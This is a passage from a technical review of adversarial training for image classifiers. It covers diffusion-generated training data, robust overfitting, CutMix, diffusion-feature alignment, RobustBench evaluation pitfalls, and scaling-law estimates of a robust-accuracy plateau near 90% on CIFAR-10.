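On TinyImageNet, robust accuracy depended heavily on the generator's training data. It was 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with images from a model trained only on TinyImageNet, and 31.30% with images from a model trained on the full ImageNet. The ImageNet model had seen many more photographs than the classifier's training set contains, so its images are in effect external data.

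The best results take a lot of computation. The 2,000-epoch run takes roughly two weeks on eight A100 graphics processors, at about 10 minutes per epoch. Generating 5 million images takes another 11 hours on four of the same processors.

### Robust overfitting returns when generated images are few

Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images and kept everything else fixed. They trained each WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs, with three original images for every seven generated ones. The third column of the table is calculated from these settings.

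| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best → final | Times each generated image is seen | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% → 45.29% | – | 91 |
| 50,000 | 55.71% → 48.85% | 280 | 171 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% → 53.42% | 140 | 274 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% → 59.11% | 70 | 365 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% → 62.77% | 28 | 395 |
| 1 million | 63.35% → 63.50% | 14 | 394 |
| 50 million | 64.53% → 64.51% | 0.3 | 395 |

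With 50,000 generated images, robust accuracy still fell by 6.9 points after its peak. It fell by less than one point with 200,000 images and didn't fall with 500,000. At least for this network and length of training, doubling the training set didn't prevent robust overfitting, but making it about ten times larger did. A longer run would repeat each image more often and might need more generated images.

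Repeating the original images doesn't seem to cause the decline by itself. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked after 91 passes through the original images. In every run with generated images, the network trained on each original image 120 times, but a large enough supply of new images seems to protect against the decline.

Adding images beyond 500,000 helped little in a 400-epoch run, but they were more useful with longer training. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800 and 67.31% after 2,400. Early stopping made almost no difference in these runs, since the best and final checkpoints never differed by more than 0.3 points.

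### Image quality and correct labels

Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of denoising steps EDM takes per image. The table shows results with 1 million images on a WRN-28-10. Unconditional EDM generates images without a requested class, so an ordinary classifier has to label them.

| Denoising steps | Class-conditional: FID | Class-conditional: robust accuracy | Unconditional: FID | Unconditional: robust accuracy |
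|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Better images gave higher robust accuracy, with diminishing returns. Going from 5 to 10 steps added about 5 points, and going from 10 to 20 added about half a point. Five identical runs had a spread of 0.12 points, so the half-point gain is probably real.

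However, FID doesn't fully explain the gains in robust accuracy. The class-conditional images made with 10 steps have a worse FID than the unconditional ones made with 20, yet they gave higher robust accuracy, possibly because their labels are more accurate. Even the 5-step images raised robust accuracy by more than 3 points over training without generated images. In the DeepMind preprint, VDVAE's images had a better FID than these 5-step images but raised robust accuracy by only about 1 point, although the two studies' setups differ too much for a close comparison.

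### When CutMix stops helping

CutMix helps much less when the training set contains many new images. The table combines the CIFAR-10 results under ℓ∞ from Rebuffi and colleagues' preprint with those of Wang and colleagues, who used EDM.

| Added images | Network | Without CutMix | With CutMix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | +3.06 |
| None | WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | +2.90 |
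| 500,000 external | WRN-28-10 | 63.05% | 62.06% | −0.99 |
| 500,000 external | WRN-70-16 | 65.88% | 66.56% | +0.68 |
| 1 million from DDPM | WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 60.73% | 0.00 |
| 1 million from DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 63.58% | 64.20% | +0.62 |
| 1 million from EDM | WRN-28-10 | 63.35% | 62.81% | −0.54 |

This pattern fits the idea that CutMix helps mainly by keeping robust accuracy steady while the weights are averaged. The external and DDPM images already prevent it from declining, so CutMix has less to improve.

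Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the smaller network's drop in robust accuracy to its limited capacity. They argue that it can't make full use of the external images, so it has no capacity left for mixed images, which are less useful. The larger network gains from CutMix, as expected under this explanation. But CutMix also slightly raised the smaller network's clean accuracy, from 89.42% to 89.90%, which one would not expect if the network were simply underfitting.

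Wang and colleagues tested four other augmentations with EDM images, and none beat ordinary padding, cropping and flipping. Cutout reached 63.30%, IDBH 63.24%, RandAugment 63.12% and AutoAugment 62.86%. They say this contradicts earlier research and suggest that the benefit of augmentation depends on the implementation. Network size may explain much of the disagreement. They ran this test only on a WRN-28-10, and in the preprint, CutMix with DDPM images gave no gain on that network either.

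CutMix can still be worth trying in other settings. Adding it to DDPM images improved the WRN-28-10 by a further 1.32 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and 1.62 points on CIFAR-100.

### Using the diffusion model's features

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Juntao Wu and colleagues kept Wang and colleagues' recipe but used a vision transformer as the classifier. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and learns how they relate. Their network, ViT-B/2, uses patches of 2×2 pixels. With 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, it reached 71.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16.

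Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, build on both results. They use the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to recognise what the picture shows despite the noise, so its features may be useful for a robust classifier. Their method, diffusion representation alignment, adds these steps to adversarial training:

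1. Add a little random noise to the clean image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model with its label, and record the features from a middle layer.
2. Attack the image as usual and record the classifier's features for the attacked version.
3. Pass the classifier's features through a small extra network that converts them to the same format.
4. Reward the classifier for making the two sets of features similar.

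The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{AT}} - \lambda \cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\; d(x+\eta, y)\big)$$

where ℓ_AT is the adversarial training loss, *h* gives the classifier's features, *g* is the extra network, *d* gives the diffusion model's features and η is the noise. The weight λ is 1.2. The method adds about 4% to the training time on CIFAR-10 and 13% on ImageNet. It adds nothing at test time, when neither the diffusion model nor the extra network is needed.

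The table shows results under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network. Both ImageNet networks started from weights pretrained on other images.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy, without → with alignment | Clean accuracy, without → with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% → 57.71% | 84.62% → 89.18% |
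| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% → 64.09% | 91.12% → 92.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% → 67.86% | 92.44% → 93.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% → 72.03% | 94.35% → 95.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 36.52% → 37.43% | 68.53% → 69.95% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40% → 51.77% | 71.91% → 74.53% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% → 56.42% | 74.40% → 76.30% |
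| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% → 55.53% | 74.67% → 76.86% |

Alignment raised both clean and robust accuracy in every row. With generated images, its gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are below one point but several times the variation between runs. Adding generated images helped more than alignment did. On ImageNet, they added 4.94 points for ConvNeXt-B without alignment, while alignment added about 2 points with or without them.

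Alignment's advantage over its closest competitor, IKL, is mostly in clean accuracy. IKL modifies the TRADES penalty. With the same WRN-28-10 and 20 million images, it reached 67.75% robust accuracy, 0.11 points below alignment, but its clean accuracy was a full point lower.

Alignment helped more against a type of attack that the networks hadn't trained on. Under an ℓ2 attack with radius 0.5, the accuracy of the WRN-28-10 with 1 million images rose by 2.49 points, from 66.70% to 69.19%, compared with 0.74 points under the ℓ∞ attack used in training.

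Huang and colleagues also tested whether other good features would work as well as the diffusion model's. They trained an ordinary classifier on noisy images, using the same architecture as the diffusion model's encoder, and aligned the robust network with that classifier's features. Robust accuracy fell from 63.35% without alignment to 62.62%. On ImageNet, aligning with features from DINOv3, MAE or CLIP, three widely used pretrained models, made training collapse within a few epochs. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, helped on CIFAR-10, but only by 0.25 points.

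Generated images and alignment also seem to change the classifier in different ways. Huang and colleagues counted the principal components (the main directions in which a network's features vary) needed to preserve 99% of its clean accuracy. A network trained with plain adversarial training needed 14. Adding generated images reduced this to 11, adding alignment instead raised it to 42, and adding both gave 15. Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated images help, and mention earlier evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones.

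Their tables give one robust accuracy per network, not separate values for the best and final checkpoints. They therefore don't show whether alignment without generated images reduces robust overfitting or only raises peak robust accuracy.

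## How to test a robust model and how the methods compare

A published robust accuracy depends on how the researchers chose the checkpoint and which attacks they ran, and it varies by chance between training runs. Methods often differ by only one or two percentage points, so any of these factors can change which method looks better.

1. Set aside about 1,000 training images and choose the checkpoint by robust accuracy on those images alone.
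2. Run the full AutoAttack on all the test images.
3. Repeat its cross-entropy attack with more steps until accuracy stops falling.
4. Repeat it at larger radii and check that accuracy keeps falling.
5. Add a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs and not its gradients.
6. Repeat the training run several times and report the spread.
7. Report robust accuracy for both the best and the final checkpoint.

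A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust or because the gradients are misleading, meaning they don't lead to the harmful perturbations that exist. Varying the number of attack steps and the radius, and adding a black-box attack, help to detect misleading gradients. At a radius of 128/255, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and if measured accuracy is still high, the attack is failing. Another clear sign of misleading gradients is a black-box attack that succeeds where gradient attacks failed.

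### The CutMix network's own checks

Rebuffi and colleagues ran most of these checks on their CutMix networks. The table shows how their WRN-28-10's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as they added each of AutoAttack's four attacks at a radius of 8/255.

| Attacks so far | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.22% |
| Cross-entropy | 61.01% |
| + targeted DLR | 57.61% |
| + FAB | 57.61% |
| + Square Attack | 57.61% |

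Stopping after the cross-entropy attack would have overstated robust accuracy by 3.4 points, more than the 3.06-point gain from CutMix. The black-box Square Attack found no further adversarial examples. The separate AA+MT test gave 57.50%, a difference of 11 images.

The accuracy of the larger WRN-70-16 leveled off after about 50 attack steps and fell gradually as the attack radius increased from 0 to 64/255. The loss surfaces around two test images were smooth, but two images are weak evidence.

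Rebuffi and colleagues made ten runs with each augmentation and measured robust accuracy of 54.44 ± 0.39% with Pad-and-Crop and 57.50 ± 0.24% with CutMix. If the ± values are standard deviations, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 0.46 points. The 3.06-point gap is almost seven times as large, so chance can't explain it. A gap below about 0.9 points between two single runs could easily be chance.

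It is unclear whether 54.44% and 57.50% are averages over the ten runs, because the paper reports the same numbers elsewhere for single chosen networks. The gap between them is too large for this to affect the comparison.

Rebuffi and colleagues report AA+MT results only for early-stopped networks, not for final checkpoints. The evidence that CutMix prevents a decline in robust accuracy therefore comes from training curves measured with PGD-40, a weaker attack.

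### Scores that fell under further attacks

Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards list several networks whose scores fell when researchers tried other attacks. The last column of the table gives the robust accuracy of the network that each defence modifies.

| Defence | Dataset | AutoAttack | After further attacks | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
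| MeanSparse, WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, RaWRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE, WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

In the first four rows, the defence appears to improve the network when tested with AutoAttack, but the further attacks show that the defence made the network less robust.

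MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network to remove small variations around each feature's average. This gives gradient-based attacks poor gradients. A successful attack replaced the operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

The neural ODE defence adds a block that solves a differential equation. Testers lowered the modified network's accuracy by 7 points with a transfer attack, in which they attacked the original network and used the resulting images against the modified one. For k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in a layer, repeating Square Attack 30 times and restarting the cross-entropy attack was enough to lower accuracy.

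RobustBench marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all, but not for the MeanSparse networks. An automatic warning therefore can't replace an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence.

Testing on too few images can be as misleading as using a weak attack. The project's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, include a demonstration that tests Carmon and colleagues' network on 50 images. Accuracy is 58% under basic PGD, 54% under the self-adjusting cross-entropy attack, and 52% after the DLR attack is added. On all 10,000 test images, accuracy under the full AutoAttack is 59.53%. This stronger test appears to give a higher accuracy only because the standard error with 50 images is about 7 percentage points.

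### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench restricts its entries to networks that a standard attack can test fairly. According to the project's instructions, a defence must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero, so that a gradient attack has something to follow.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image. With a random defence, each gradient describes only one random version of the network.
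- It doesn't run an optimisation loop to classify an image, because such loops make gradients expensive or unreliable.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. For example, the rules exclude diffusion purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before the network classifies it. Huang and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have exposed weaknesses in this method's use of randomness. Adversarially trained networks normally meet all three rules.

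RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks from outside researchers, partly to discourage defences that work only against AutoAttack. It ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy under any accepted attack. MeanSparse therefore ranks second on CIFAR-10 even though it has the highest AutoAttack score.

The leaderboard's "extra data" column can also mislead. It counts real images from outside the dataset, but not images from a generative model trained only on the dataset. The top CIFAR-10 network therefore counts as using no extra data, although it was trained on 300 million generated images.

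### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods. The radius is 8/255 for CIFAR under ℓ∞, 128/255 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and 4/255 for ImageNet. "Averaging" means weight averaging with ordinary padding and cropping, unless the row also lists CutMix. The AA+MT results come from Rebuffi and colleagues. Most of the AutoAttack results come from RobustBench and its instructions, and the ConvNeXt-B results come from Huang and colleagues. The years are publication years.

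| Dataset, norm | Method | Architecture | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Early stopping | WRN-34-20 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% | AutoAttack | 2020 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Early stopping, TRADES | WRN-28-10 | None | – | 53.66% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Averaging | WRN-28-10 | None | 84.32% | 54.44% | AA+MT | 2021 |
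| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Averaging, CutMix | WRN-28-10 | None | 86.22% | 57.50% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | AWP | WRN-34-10 | None | 85.36% | 56.17% | AutoAttack | 2020 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Averaging | WRN-34-10 | None | 84.89% | 55.13% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Averaging, CutMix | WRN-34-10 | None | 86.18% | 58.09% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Averaging | WRN-70-16 | None | 86.02% | 57.17% | AA+MT | 2021 |
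| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Averaging, CutMix | WRN-70-16 | None | 87.25% | 60.07% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Averaging | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 85.97% | 60.73% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Averaging, CutMix | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 87.33% | 60.73% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Averaging | WRN-28-10 | 20 million, EDM | 92.44% | 67.31% | AutoAttack | 2023 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Averaging | WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% | AutoAttack | 2023 |
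| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Averaging | WRN-94-16 | 300 million, three generators | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Early stopping | PreAct ResNet-18 | None | 88.67% | 67.68% | AutoAttack | 2020 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | AWP | WRN-34-10 | None | 88.51% | 73.66% | AutoAttack | 2020 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Averaging | WRN-28-10 | None | 88.60% | 72.56% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Averaging, CutMix | WRN-28-10 | None | 91.35% | 76.12% | AA+MT | 2021 |
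| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Averaging | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 90.24% | 77.37% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Averaging, CutMix | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 91.79% | 78.69% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Averaging | WRN-28-10 | EDM images | 95.16% | 83.68% | AutoAttack | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Early stopping | PreAct ResNet-18 | None | 53.83% | 18.95% | AutoAttack | 2020 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | AWP | WRN-34-10 | None | 60.38% | 28.86% | AutoAttack | 2020 |
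| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Averaging | WRN-28-10 | None | 59.05% | 28.75% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Averaging, CutMix | WRN-28-10 | None | 62.97% | 30.50% | AA+MT | 2021 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Averaging | WRN-28-10 | 50 million, EDM | 72.58% | 38.83% | AutoAttack | 2023 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Plain adversarial training | ResNet-50 | None | 62.56% | 29.22% | AutoAttack | 2019 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Plain adversarial training | ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91% | 49.40% | AutoAttack | 2026 |
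| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Generated images | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 54.34% | AutoAttack | 2026 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Generated images, alignment | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 76.30% | 56.42% | AutoAttack | 2026 |

Where an "Averaging" row comes just before an "Averaging, CutMix" row, the two networks have the same architecture, added images and training recipe, except that the second also uses CutMix.

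If the uncertain figure of 53.66% is right, the WRN-28-10 with early stopping and the one with weight averaging differ only in the averaging. The last two ImageNet rows differ only in whether training used alignment with a diffusion model's features.

The other comparisons change several things at once. The networks trained with DDPM images also trained for twice as many epochs as those without, used larger batches, and averaged their weights over a shorter period. The AWP network has the same architecture as two of Rebuffi and colleagues' networks, and its robust accuracy lies between theirs, but the training settings and tests differ. Early stopping looks especially weak under ℓ2 and on CIFAR-100 partly because the early-stopped networks there are much smaller than the others.

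The choice of test matters most on CIFAR-100. Rebuffi and colleagues' CutMix WRN-28-10 has 30.50% robust accuracy under AA+MT but 29.80% under AutoAttack. Their WRN-70-16 drops from 33.24% under AA+MT to 32.43% under AutoAttack. AWP's lead over averaging is therefore probably larger than the 0.11 points in the table.

On ImageNet, architecture and pretraining affect robust accuracy more than the choice among the methods compared here. Plain adversarial training gives about 20 percentage points more robust accuracy with a pretrained ConvNeXt-B than with the ResNet-50.

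### The leading networks

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a WRN-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy. Next were MeanSparse with 73.10%, a smaller WRN-82-8 with 71.59%, and a modified WRN-70-16 with 71.07%. All four depend on tens or hundreds of millions of generated images. The best entry that lists no added images of any kind had 58.09%. Rebuffi and colleagues' CutMix WRN-70-16 has a higher robust accuracy, 60.07%, but isn't on the leaderboard.

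Progress on CIFAR-100 has been slower. A WRN-70-16 from 2023 still led in April 2026, with 42.66%. The copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms also lists a 2023 network first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, with 84.97%. Its top ImageNet network is a Swin-L, a type of vision transformer, with 59.68%. The second has 59.56%, a difference of six images if the test used 5,000, as in the project's example command.

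Methods ranked close together by robust accuracy can differ widely in clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a more accurate ordinary one, ranks third on CIFAR-100 with 41.80% robust accuracy. It trails the leader by 0.9 points, but its clean accuracy is 83.08%, compared with the leader's 75.22%.

### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) presented the 73.71% network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They asked why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had barely passed 70% when clean accuracy was close to 100%, and whether more computation could close the gap. To find out, they fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

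They trained eight Wide ResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights, following Wang and colleagues' recipe. The training images came from EDM and two newer generators, PFGM++ and discriminator guidance. They varied the number of generation steps to produce seven levels of image quality, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Each network trained on between 5 million and 100 million images and used almost all of them only once, so the results show how much adding new images helps.

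One of their formulas is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B(1+\mathrm{FID})^\zeta}{D^\beta} + E(1+\mathrm{FID})^\epsilon$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. The last term is the loss that remains however large both become. Here ε is a fitted constant, not the perturbation radius. The training fitted the other constants too.

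They fitted most of the constants to 40 runs with images generated with discriminator guidance, then fitted the effect of image quality using three sets of EDM images. The formula also accurately predicted the loss for two sets of images that they had not used in the fit.

Computation grows in proportion to *N* × *D*. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that one adversarial training step takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, nine times as much as an ordinary step. Ten PGD steps account for 20 of these, and the clean predictions for the attack account for one more. The other six come from the TRADES loss, which takes two forward passes and a backward pass equivalent to four.

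For high-quality images, the formula implies that the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate. With ten times as much computation, the network should have about 3.0 times as many weights and train on 3.3 times as many images. By this measure, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for the computation used to train it.

A WRN-82-8 trained with the same amount of computation supports this conclusion. It has 79 million weights and reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while the WRN-70-16 has 267 million and reached 70.69%. The data mixture also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, reached 71.7%.

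The WRN-94-16 was trained on 500 million generated samples drawn from 300 million different images, plus one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Training used more than 10²¹ floating-point operations.

### The predicted plateau near 90%

Extrapolating the formula to perfect images and unlimited computation gives a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors from 2024. They conclude that larger networks and more data alone aren't a practical solution.

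The plateau is much less certain than the advice on how to divide computation. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is up to a billion times what the study's largest run used, so a small error in the fitted curve could change the estimate enormously. The tests on new image sets used only amounts of computation similar to those used to fit the curve. The curve is also based on accuracies measured with PGD-40, which are about one point higher than those measured with AutoAttack.

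The predicted plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve with no minimum loss. For PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the main formula's minimum of 0.56 for those images. A third formula supports the plateau, with a minimum of 0.55, but like the main formula it includes a minimum-loss term. The fitted value of this term could have been almost zero in both formulas but wasn't, which is some evidence for a plateau but doesn't prove that robust accuracy must stop near 90%.

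### Images that people also misclassify

Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether the test itself causes some of the remaining error. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people from the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals, rating their confidence each time. GPT-4, OpenAI's language and image model, also classified the attacked versions.

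The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31% under the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, the attack could make a horse look like a different animal. The rest did not clearly show any class.

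Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. This correction can only raise the network's score, because the team looked for invalid images only among those the network had misclassified. Some images that the network classified correctly may also no longer fit their labels.

The study is strong evidence that an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 doesn't always preserve what people see in a CIFAR-10 image, but weaker evidence for a limit of exactly 90%. Its three participants were a small and unusual sample because they all belonged to the research team, and the images were attacks on a single network. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more easily. Human accuracy could therefore fall as networks improve, so its close match with the predicted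 plateau may be a coincidence.

Human mistakes also don't strictly limit how accurate a network can be. If images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, as Li and Li assume, a classifier could in principle recover the original label of every attacked image, though it would then disagree with people about what some of those images show.

In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks can create invalid images during training as well. This supports Dong and colleagues' argument that adversarial training introduces wrong labels, but it doesn't show how much those labels contribute to the decline in robust accuracy seen in robust overfitting.

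### Results since 2024

MeanSparse later fell short of the 2024 record under the BPDA attack. The best network that Huang and colleagues trained, in 2026, is also below the record, at 72.03%.

A vision transformer trained on images generated by a diffusion model passed the record in 2025, with 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. RobustBench's April 2026 leaderboards don't include it. The transformer's CIFAR-10 result is 1.26 points above the WRN-94-16's and about 15 points below the predicted plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws only to Wide ResNets, so a different architecture could need much less computation than those laws predict, or level off at a different accuracy.
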